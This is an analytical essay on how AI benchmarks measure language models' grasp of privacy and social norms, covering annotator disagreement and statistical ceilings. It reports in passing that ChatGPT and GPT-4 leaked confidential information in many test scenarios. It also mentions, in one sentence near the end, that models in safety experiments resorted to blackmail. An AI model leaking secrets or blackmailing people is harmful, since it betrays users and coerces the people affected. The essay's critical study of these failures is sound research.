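Mireshghallah and colleagues reported that GPT-4's correlation with human judgments dropped from 0.8 in tier 1 to 0.1 in tier 3, and concluded that agreement falls as the tasks become more nuanced. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has replaced many times since. Even for that version, the correlations are weak evidence for the conclusion.

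The decline isn't steady. GPT-4 agreed with people much more closely on the short stories (0.76) than on the one-sentence vignettes they came from (0.47), although the stories were supposed to be harder.

Tier 1 also has only ten items. If the researchers computed the correlation over the ten averages, its margin of error is very wide. The standard method converts the correlation $r$ to a value $z$ whose standard error depends only on the number of items $n$:

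$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, $z$ is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.38. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ is 0.36 to 1.84, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.34 and 0.95. With the more exact correlation of 0.86, the interval is 0.50 to 0.97. On the 98 one-sentence vignettes, a correlation of 0.47 has an interval of 0.30 to 0.61. The last two intervals overlap, so ten items are too few to establish how much worse GPT-4 did on the vignettes.

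The problem with the tier 3 figure of 0.10 is instead that the human labels hardly vary. Only nine of the 270 scenarios had a majority for revealing the secret, each with three votes out of five. A model that kept every secret would match the majority on the other 261 scenarios, yet its correlation would be undefined because Pearson's formula would divide by zero.

A model that reveals some secrets can't score well either. GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once in ten attempts in 22 per cent of scenarios, or about 59. If each scenario is coded as 1 for disclosure and 0 for silence, for the annotators and the model alike, GPT-4's correlation with the annotators would be only 0.35 even if those 59 included all nine scenarios where annotators favoured disclosure. ChatGPT leaked in 93 per cent, so its highest possible correlation on the same coding is 0.05, which matches its reported correlation.

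The leak rates are much better evidence. ChatGPT revealed secrets in nearly every scenario, even when told to consider privacy norms, while annotators almost always preferred keeping them. This is a serious failure, and it has little to do with how complex the scenario was.

Mireshghallah and colleagues collected no human judgements for tier 4, because they had written the scenarios so that disclosure would be wrong. In one, coworkers discuss Kate's health before she joins a meeting and agree to keep it between themselves. In the abstract, they nevertheless describe GPT-4 and ChatGPT as revealing information "in contexts that humans would not" 39 and 57 per cent of the time, respectively. The judgement that disclosure is wrong is the researchers' own, though hardly anyone would dispute it in Kate's case.

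Newer models have largely solved this part of the test. Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked no secrets on tier 4. That paper reported only leaks, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues had also counted how often a model left out the announcement that everyone needed to hear, since a model can avoid leaking anything by writing an empty summary.

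### The case against preferences and statutes

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine projects that apply contextual integrity to language models, including ConfAIde, and judged that all nine used a stand-in for privacy norms. Some relied on crowd preferences and others on the law. None assessed whether a norm was legitimate.

Their main example against crowd preferences is disease reporting. US health authorities require doctors to report certain illnesses. Patients may think this inappropriate because it breaks the confidentiality they expected. But reporting serves public health, one of the purposes of medicine, so under contextual integrity it can be appropriate even if most patients would rather it didn't happen. A benchmark that used patients' preferences as gold labels would penalise a model for accepting it.

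The example is hypothetical, since Shvartzshnaider and Duddu cite no survey in which patients object. It is also an objection to a particular survey question more than to surveys in general. Doctors know they have to report these diseases and presumably expect their colleagues to do so. By Bicchieri's definition, that could well be a social norm among doctors, whatever patients would prefer. A researcher would probably discover it by asking people "what is a doctor expected to do here?" but might miss it by asking "are you comfortable with this?"

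Laws also fail as a stand-in, but because an act can be legal and still violate someone's privacy. Photographing a stranger on a train may be one example. Expectations also differ between communities that live under the same law. Several benchmarks nonetheless take their labels from legal sources. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes GoldCoin as generating cases from HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and PrivaCI-Bench as using information flows from real court decisions. A model that scores well on these can apply the law, which is useful to a hospital's compliance office, but it may still give bad advice about photographing people on trains. In the disease example, though, the statute gives the right answer and patients' preferences may not, so neither source is reliably closer to the norm.

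*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting the information that users type into chatbots. More than three quarters of them proposed a framework meant for every use, from grammar help to medical advice. The choice of labels will also matter for training, now that projects such as *PrivacyAlign* (2026) aim to align agents with contextual privacy.

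### The case for surveys

The best argument for crowd ratings is that they give researchers the most direct evidence of what people expect. Norms depend on people's beliefs about one another, and the obvious way to learn about beliefs is to ask. Researchers were crowdsourcing privacy norms before they turned to language models, and *Capable but Careless* (2026) traces the current benchmarks back to that work. Without surveys, researchers would have to rely on statutes or their own judgement. Some of the researchers who built CI-Bench, another benchmark, labelled its scenarios themselves, and the team acknowledged that the labels may not reflect norms.

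The 2016 study offers some support for this reply. According to Mireshghallah and colleagues, it found no statistically significant relationship between people's privacy preferences and their age, gender or general concern about privacy. The details of the vignette, such as who was collecting the information and why, explained the ratings better. Shared norms would produce that pattern, and shared tastes could too, but individual quirks alone probably would not.

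Many researchers also claim less than their critics suggest. Mireshghallah and colleagues wrote that they "do not intend to be the arbiter of privacy". Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point for studying preferences and say that their objections don't make the existing work obsolete. They mention a project in which Ghalebikesabi and co-authors used eight annotators to gauge expectations across the population, not the annotators' own preferences. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu still decided that the project failed their test for using norms, which seems harsh, because a question about the population is much closer to what the theory requires.

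Some critics find crowd labels too personal, while others find them too general. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) accepts that statutes and pooled crowd judgements capture the public's general expectations, but objects that they miss what an individual user wants. Both criticisms can be fair, because an average of five people's preferences may match neither the norm of a medical practice nor the wishes of a particular patient.

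How far the reply succeeds depends on the claim being made about the model. A well-worded survey can provide the evidence of members' expectations needed to show that a model knows a group's established norms. Claiming that a model protects privacy in Nissenbaum's sense also requires defending the norms themselves, for which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu propose deliberation among experts.

### Asking users about norms and preferences separately

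In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 respond to 90 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as answering an email when the thread contains private details. They then asked 94 people in the United States to rate five scenarios each. Each person rated both how far the response respected privacy norms and whether it respected their own privacy preferences, among other things. *IDP-Bench* (2026) notes that models often behave differently on PrivacyLens when they perform a task than when they answer questions about it.

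Participants judged that the response mostly or completely complied with privacy norms in 78 per cent of evaluations, and that it respected their preferences in 83 per cent. But they disagreed a good deal about individual scenarios. In one, GPT-5 put a temporary password in an email. Two participants found this acceptable, while others said that credentials should never be sent by email. In another, GPT-5 included children's names in a message to a childcare support network, and three of the five participants thought that this violated privacy norms.

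If everyone knew the norms, participants should have agreed more about norms than about preferences. All the participants who rated a scenario gave the same answer about norms in 12 per cent of scenarios, against 5 per cent for preferences. But at least two of them chose opposite ends of the scale in 30 per cent of scenarios for norms, against 11 per cent for preferences. Participants may have disagreed about norms because the phrase "privacy norms" doesn't specify whose norms. One may have thought of office etiquette and another of a company's security policy.

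Wu and colleagues found low agreement among participants (an alpha of 0.36). They also had five models (GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and a small Mistral model) fill in the same survey five times each, and the models' alpha was 0.78. This figure treats all 25 runs as separate raters, so one comparison in six is between two runs of the same model, but the five models clearly agreed with each other much more than people did.

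The human figure may be lower because most ratings were favourable. Chance alone then produces little disagreement, so even modest disagreement within items lowers alpha. Suppose participants could answer only "favourable" or "unfavourable" and 83 per cent of answers were favourable. Two answers picked at random would differ 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 28 per cent of the time. If two people rating the same response differed 18 per cent of the time, alpha would be 1 − 0.18/0.28, or 0.36. If favourable and unfavourable answers were evenly split, the same 18 per cent would give an alpha of 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64.

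ConfAIde's third tier is an extreme case. Almost all annotators voted to keep almost every secret, so pairs of them agreed 90.8 per cent of the time, but alpha was 0.07. An alpha that low provides very little evidence about whether people share a norm of keeping secrets.

The lopsided ratings can't account for all the disagreement that Wu and colleagues found. People chose opposite ends of a scale in 30 per cent of scenarios, which is real disagreement. The published alpha also covers five-point ratings on several questions, including how sensitive the information was, and participants may not have answered those questions favourably. The invented example therefore shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

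Wu and colleagues also checked whether each model could at least predict the average participant. They reported rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.68, but this range combines two kinds of question and omits the lowest result.

| Model | Helpfulness questions | Privacy questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Mistral | 0.25 | 0.07 |

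Three of the models did moderately well on privacy and the other two did badly, which the combined range obscures. Even GPT-5's 0.68 isn't a measure of agreement about norms, because the privacy column pools four questions and only one of them concerned norms. The others covered the participant's preferences, how sensitive the information was, and the participant's willingness to share it with a language model.

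### Matching the average person

A larger study found models much closer to the average. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, collected 250 texts from ten sources, including Reddit confessions, mental-health forums, Yelp reviews and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They asked 677 people in 45 countries to rate how private each text was, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private), and gave 13 models the same instructions. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old.

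People again agreed only loosely with one another, with an alpha of 0.39. The models agreed strongly with the average human rating of a text, but much less with individual people. On posts from a mental-health forum, for instance, the human average was 3.2 and GPT-4o's was 3.4, though Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 4.5.

Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models capture a general view of privacy but not individual views, and that a model agrees with a random person about as well as two people agree with each other. The second conclusion is shaky because each participant rated only two of the 25 texts from each source, so two participants would have had fewer than two texts in common on average. That is far too few to measure how well a particular pair agrees, even if the researchers average over many pairs.

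A bigger difficulty for privacy norms is that the question "How private is this text?" doesn't specify a recipient or a transmission principle. It is appropriate for someone to describe their depression to fellow sufferers on a forum, but not for an employer to circulate the post. Participants had to fill this gap themselves, and they did so differently. Some rated by topic and considered mental health private. Another rated any text harmless if it didn't identify the writer, however intimate it was. These two approaches would give opposite ratings to an anonymous post about depression, even if both people agreed on who should see it. A model that matches the average of such ratings is therefore matching a mix of answers to two different questions.

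### Sorting items by how far people agree

Researchers can also separate the items on which people agree from those on which they don't. Shen and colleagues did this in EAPrivacy, a benchmark for models that control robots and similar agents in homes, offices and hospitals. In its second tier, the model rates actions, such as starting to clean a room during a private meeting, from 1 (most inappropriate) to 5 (most appropriate). Five raters with PhD-level training rated 108 actions, and Shen and colleagues grouped the actions by rating variance. The last three columns show the average distance between the model's rating and the mean human rating, so lower is better.

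| Variance among raters | Share of actions | Average human rater | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 71.3% | 0.49 | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 24.1% | 0.82 | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| 1.0 or more | 4.6% | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| All actions | 100% | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.38 |

If human disagreement explained the models' errors, the models should have done nearly as well as people where people agree. They didn't. On the actions with the least disagreement, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model overall, was more than twice as far from the mean as a typical rater. (The bottom band has only five actions, so its figures mean little.)

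The human baseline somewhat understates how much raters differ, because each rater's own score presumably counts towards the mean. With five raters, that shrinks the distance by a fifth. Measured against the mean of the other four, the average rater would be off by 0.61/0.8 = 0.76, which is still much less than any model's error.

In another tier, Shen and colleagues set what they call social norms against personal privacy. An agent hears a cry for help from a neighbouring flat, and the correct response is to alert the authorities. All 11 models in their breakdown chose correctly whenever the five raters were unanimous. The models differed only on the remaining third of items, where one rater dissented. Under contextual integrity, however, if the norms of neighbourliness call for reporting a cry for help, the report is an appropriate flow of information and sacrifices no privacy.

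Shen and colleagues told their raters to judge by US legal and social norms. This is better than asking for opinions because it names a society, but it combines law with custom, and the two can conflict. All five raters came from one university campus. They may have agreed on most actions because the norm is clear throughout the United States, or because people on the same campus tend to think alike. Sorting the items by agreement can't distinguish between these explanations.

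## What does a high correlation with average human ratings show?

On EAPrivacy, every model's ratings were further from the human average than a typical rater's were. Strimling and colleagues found the reverse in a 2025 study of everyday conduct, where the models' predictions came closer to the average American ratings than almost every participant's ratings did. This is good evidence that the models had learned a lot about average American opinion, but much weaker evidence that they can predict it better than people can. A high correlation is also possible when a model's ratings are consistently too strict or badly wrong about particular kinds of conduct.

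### The contest with 555 participants

Strimling and colleagues combined 37 behaviours, such as flirting, spitting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. The study also had 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 randomly chosen scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). A typical scenario received about 40 ratings.

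The researchers gave the models a different task, which was to imagine people from the United States rating a scenario and estimate the average rating, using up to two decimal places. They ran each prompt five times and averaged the replies. They then calculated the mean absolute error of each model and each participant relative to the human average.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants beaten | Participants beaten with whole-number estimates |
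|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance in the average ratings, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.94. GPT-5 did best on this measure, at 91 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, at 82 per cent. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, but rounding the models' estimates to match made little difference. Newer models have since replaced all four.

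### Predicting an average and giving an opinion

Haggstrom's (2025) blog post about the study, *LLM knowledge of social norms*, described the game as "rigged in favor of humans" because people's own answers define what counts as correct. But the correct answer was the average rating, and only the models were asked to estimate it. Someone who rates cursing in a bar 8 when the average is 6 may mind cursing less than most people do, and may know it, but the study still counts the two-point difference as error.

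The published figures indicate how large such differences were. The averages had a median standard error of 0.32. Multiplying that by the square root of 40, the number of ratings, gives a standard deviation of about 2 points for individual ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean distance from the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

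so a typical participant would miss by about 1.6 points. Now suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. It would miss by only 1.2 points and beat the typical participant, even though its errors would be about three-quarters larger than GPT-4.5's.

GPT-4.5 was much more accurate than this imaginary model, so its win isn't an artefact. But the percentage of participants a model beats is a poor measure of its accuracy. With whole-number estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 per cent of participants, even though its mean error was 27 per cent larger than GPT-4.5's (0.95 against 0.75).

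Disagreement among people also makes it easier for a model to match the average rating more closely than individual people do. If half of a panel rates an action 1 and the other half rates it 8, the average is 4.5 and every person's rating is 3.5 points away from it. A model that answers 4.5 gets a perfect score with a rating that nobody on the panel gave.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), which studies a different kind of rating, presents two human baselines. The first is how well a typical rater's answers correlate with everyone else's, and the second is the highest correlation that noise in the averages would allow. A model can easily pass the first and still fall well short of the second.

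Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that appropriateness ratings already estimate a shared standard. With a standard deviation of 2, roughly a third of ratings would be more than two points from the average, even for behaviour as familiar as eating on a bus. If ratings were only estimates of a shared standard, errors that large would mean that Americans know their own customs very poorly. Some of the spread surely comes from differences in taste, and some from people using the scale differently or picturing different things when they read a short phrase. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch in tasks as a limitation and suggest giving people and models the same prediction task.

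Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, did something close to this for common sense. They showed 4,407 statements to 34 models, and 50 of them to each of 2,046 people. They asked both groups whether they agreed with each statement and whether most other people would. The two answers can differ, as when Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

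Nguyen and colleagues combined two scores, one for sharing the majority's view and one for predicting it. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5 per cent of people, and 24 of the 34 models fell below the human median. The study doesn't show how GPT-4.5 would have done, because the models were from 2024 or earlier, the statements weren't mainly about norms, and the combined score also rewards sharing the majority's view. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model would still beat 100 per cent of people if people were also predicting the average.

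### What a correlation leaves out

Besides ignoring a constant shift, Pearson's correlation ignores any stretching or squeezing of the scale. If a model's rating of every item is

$$m_i = a + b\,h_i \qquad (b > 0)$$

where $h_i$ is the human average, the correlation is exactly 1 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so it has the same limitation. A model can therefore be two points too strict about everything, or squeeze all its ratings towards the middle of the scale, and still explain 100 per cent of the variance.

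Lin's concordance correlation coefficient penalises both faults. With $s_{hm}$ for the covariance of the two sets of ratings, $s_h^2$ and $s_m^2$ for their variances, and bars for their means, it is

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,s_{hm}}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

It equals 1 only if the model's ratings match the human averages exactly. Suppose people's average ratings of four scenarios are 2, 4, 6 and 8, on the scale from 0 to 9.

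| Imaginary model | Its ratings | Pearson | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points too strict | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Squeezed to a quarter of the spread | 4.25, 4.75, 5.25, 5.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.47 |
| Stretched by 30 per cent | 1.1, 3.7, 6.3, 8.9 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Mean absolute error and concordance both reveal the faults in the first two models, but they rank the models differently. The strict model rates the third scenario 4 (slightly inappropriate), while people rate it 6 (fairly acceptable). The squeezed model rates the first scenario 4.25 (nearly neutral), while people rate it 2 (rude). Which fault matters more depends on the use. A researcher can identify the fault by also reporting the average signed difference between the model's ratings and people's ratings, and the ratio of their standard deviations.

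Concordance on its own can also be misleading, because it can be high even when two sets of scores differ in their average level. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a medical study, compared GPT-4o's scores for hair loss with those that clinicians gave in person. The mean difference was 9 points on a 100-point scale, but the concordance coefficient was still 0.866, not far below the Pearson correlation of 0.903.

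The problem appears in the American norm study, where GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 but had a larger mean error (0.81 against 0.68). Linearly rescaling each model's ratings to best fit the human averages would have given GPT-5 the smaller squared errors. GPT-5 was slightly better at predicting how the scenarios compare with one another but worse at placing them on the rating scale.

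Newer models show the same split. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The figures below are averages over the 90 societies.

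| Model | Pearson | Mean absolute error | Average signed difference | Model's spread ÷ people's spread | Respondents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.44 | 1.51 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.32 | 1.58 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.68 | −0.19 | 1.33 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.64 | 1.42 | 46% |

All four models were too strict on average and exaggerated the differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tied for the lowest correlation, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest error and beat by far the most respondents, while GPT-5.4 beat fewer than half. Respondents again gave their own ratings, so the comparison favours models that predict the average, but a model that is too strict and too extreme can still do badly.

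Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and co-authors found similar exaggeration in moral judgements. They compared two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, yet the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral actions too favourably and bad ones too harshly. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations, while the average human ratings had 57 different values. Averaging explains part of this difference, because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere on the scale, but a model that uses nine scores must still give the same score to situations that people rate differently.

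The direction of the bias can vary between models. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), every open-source model overestimated how wrong situations were, while the closed models other than Claude came close to human ratings. For hate speech, *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated this tendency separately from the content of the items by giving each rater a severity value. All the models differed from the median human rater in the same direction.

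### Reading in class, mumbling at the movies

GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend in one's own room, predicting 3.02 when participants' average rating was 7.72. Its second largest was on reading in church, where it predicted 2.73 and the average was 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. A low rating would be sensible for reading a novel in church, so the error may be partly due to the ambiguity of the three-word description.

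Misses like these hardly affect the overall score. GPT-4.5's ten worst predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, but there were 555 scenarios. Getting all ten exactly right would have lowered its mean absolute error only from 0.68 to 0.62.

The misses also follow a pattern. Three of the ten are about reading, although reading is only one of the 37 behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4 did even worse on one of them. It judged reading in class inappropriate, rating it about 2.2, while people rated it 7.9. Its overall figure of 82 per cent of variance explained doesn't show this. Averaging the signed errors separately for each behaviour and each situation would reveal such clusters and require no new data.

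Small changes in wording can expose other failures. In a 2023 study by Dillion and co-authors, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed the meaning of 30 of those scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" as immoral (−2.94) and cutting it off "to shave him" as close to neutral (0.48). GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions −3.90 and −3.82. It also rated closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito almost as immoral as closing it on an elderly neighbour.

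These failures show that a correlation of 0.95 on one set of sentences doesn't guarantee sensible ratings of sentences that look almost the same. They don't show how often newer models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Schröder and colleagues wrote these variants to expose models' mistakes, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it was current.

### When several models agree

Only GPT-4.5 made the waving error; the other three models came within 1.2 points of the human average. But all four underestimated the acceptability of mumbling at the movies, which people rated 4.00 and the models rated between 1.04 and 1.92. All four models also overestimated the acceptability of kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues speculate that the word "mumble" generally has negative connotations, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema, and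 that films and novels make kissing there seem more acceptable than it is.

Someone who checked GPT-4.5's answer about mumbling by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro would have got another answer near 1, and might have taken this as confirmation. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), with an average of 0.49. If $n$ models have errors of equal size and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, averaging their answers reduces error only as much as averaging

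$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent models would. For four models and a correlation of 0.49, that is 4/2.47, or about 1.6. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could never raise it much above 2. Noise in the human averages accounts for some of the correlation, since all the models face the same averages, but probably only about 0.1 of the 0.49.

Models also share mistakes outside the study of norms. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer to test questions, and that more accurate models did so more often. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), averaging the answers of more people continued to help after adding more models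 had stopped helping. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another, because their remaining mistakes tend to be the same.

### Knowledge of average American opinion

Strimling and colleagues showed that models in 2025 could estimate, from a phrase of a few words describing some conduct, how an online panel of Americans would rate it on average. The panel was recruited for balance in age, gender, education and politics, and the estimates were usually off by less than a point on a ten-point scale. This is useful to a developer who wants a rough idea of whether most Americans would mind something, provided the scenario isn't one of the odd ones.

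It is less clear how much of this knowledge is specifically American. Within each of the 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 across scenarios. For each scenario, they then tested whether the models could predict which societies approved of it more. The average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, although sampling noise would have allowed about 0.90. The differences between societies were also less than half as large in the models' predictions as in the survey.

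A model can thus get a high correlation within a country largely by reproducing what most countries have in common, for instance that people mind shouting in anger more than talking. The survey used convenience samples that averaged 70 per cent students, but changing "people" to "university students" in GPT-5's prompt barely improved its predictions. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own predictions for the United States. But the actual American ratings were only the 4th to 24th closest among the 90 societies, depending on the model.

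These predictions also don't show what a model will do. The researchers asked the models what Americans would say, and a model can answer that correctly regardless of how it behaves when writing an email or running a program for someone. Haggstrom criticised a blog post by three of the study's researchers for treating knowledge of norms as if it were willingness to follow them. People often break norms they know. He argued that models that resorted to blackmail in safety experiments almost certainly knew that people disapprove of it.

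## How does disagreement among annotators limit the score?

Even a model that predicted exactly how the average American rates every scenario would fall short of a perfect score on most norm datasets, because each gold label comes from a small panel, often three or five people, and another panel would have produced some different labels. Researchers can estimate the ceiling, the highest average score a perfect predictor could get given this noise. But they can't determine from the ceiling whether annotators disagreed because someone clicked carelessly or because they have different views about how people should behave, and these two kinds of disagreement need to be handled differently.

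### Why annotators disagree

In the invented example, five workers rated reading a novel in church 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The 4 has several possible explanations.

| Source of disagreement | Why the worker answered 4 | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Clicked without reading | Ask the same worker again later |
| Unclear item | Thought "acceptable" meant "legal" | Reword the question and see if answers converge |
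| Missing context | Pictured a tourist in the back row | Add the detail and see if answers converge |
| Different values | Sees nothing wrong with it | See if the answer is stable and varies with people's backgrounds |

The most direct test of carelessness is to ask annotators the same question twice. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used a public dataset of online comments, labelled toxic or not, in which annotators had sometimes judged the same comment twice. On comments that 55 to 60 per cent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted their own earlier answer 29 per cent of the time, whereas two different annotators would disagree nearly half the time. Carelessness therefore can't explain all of the disagreement.

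A stable answer doesn't prove a difference in values, though, because a worker who pictured a tourist the first time will probably picture one again. Testing the effect of context requires supplying it, as Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) did for word meanings in *SCRIBE*. They asked 921 people to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly properties such as harm apply to words such as "knife". The average rating was 3.23 for words on their own, 2.67 in sentences designed to weaken the association and 4.23 in sentences designed to strengthen it. Raters who see only "knife" have to imagine the missing context, much as people who see only "reading in church" have to imagine what book is being read.

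Annotators can also report that they need more context, if the researchers let them. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected verdicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. One of the five possible verdicts is that the reader needs more information, and it made up only 2.1 per cent of judgements. This figure is probably a poor guide to how often context was missing, since readers can assume missing details without noticing.

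Clearer instructions don't always reduce disagreement, even though unclear instructions should be the easiest cause to fix. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve agreement.

Some disagreement follows patterns that carelessness wouldn't produce, which is evidence that people really do differ. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85 per cent of comments, and their experience of harassment influenced what they considered toxic. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) compares disagreement across five datasets, including Social Chemistry 101 and part of Scruples, and concludes that the topic affects how much annotators disagree, whereas random clicking would produce equal disagreement on every topic.

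Quality checks often ignore these distinctions. For a second dataset, in which workers chose the less ethical of two actions, Lourie and colleagues vetted workers with a program that estimates each worker's reliability from how well they agree with the others. This catches people who click at random, but it can also exclude a careful worker who holds an unusual view.

### The highest correlation a model can expect

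Suppose rater $j$'s rating of item $i$ is the population's average for that item, $t_i$, plus a personal deviation, $e_{ij}$:

$$x_{ij} = t_i + e_{ij}$$

Write $\sigma_t^2$ for the variance of the true averages across items and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variance of the deviations. The reliability of a single rater is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

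$$R_1 = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Averaging $k$ independent raters leaves the true averages alone and divides the variance of the deviations by $k$. The reliability of the panel's average is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

which is the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.3, three raters have 0.9/1.6 = 0.56 and five have 1.5/2.2 = 0.68.

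$R_k$ is also the correlation to expect between two panels of $k$ raters each. The panels share the true averages but have separate deviations, so their covariance is $\sigma_t^2$, and each panel's variance is $\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives $R_k$.

A perfect predictor is different because it has no deviations of its own. It answers $t_i$ every time, so its standard deviation is just $\sigma_t$, and its correlation with the panel is

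$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/k}} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

Reliability is measured between two noisy panels, whereas the ceiling is the score of a perfect predictor, which has no noise, against one noisy panel. The ceiling is therefore the square root of the reliability, which is higher than the reliability itself unless the labels are perfect or pure noise.

| Raters per item | Expected correlation between two panels | Ceiling for a perfect predictor |
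|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Researchers often confuse the two columns. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to show that a system can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, contrary to what they describe as a common claim. A model with a correlation of 0.75 against five raters could still improve by 0.08, even though it would seem to have passed a limit of 0.68.

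*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* calls both of its human baselines ceilings, but only the square root of reliability is a ceiling. The other baseline is a typical rater's correlation with the average of five others. With a single-rater reliability of 0.3, it would be only about $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.68} = 0.45$.

Averaging across raters made the word ratings that Kolling and colleagues collected much more reliable. For words without a sentence, a single rater's reliability was 0.40, but the average of eight raters had a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92. Their system, which averages the scores of four models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings. That is 80 per cent of the ceiling, so most of the shortfall came from the system, not from noise in the ratings.

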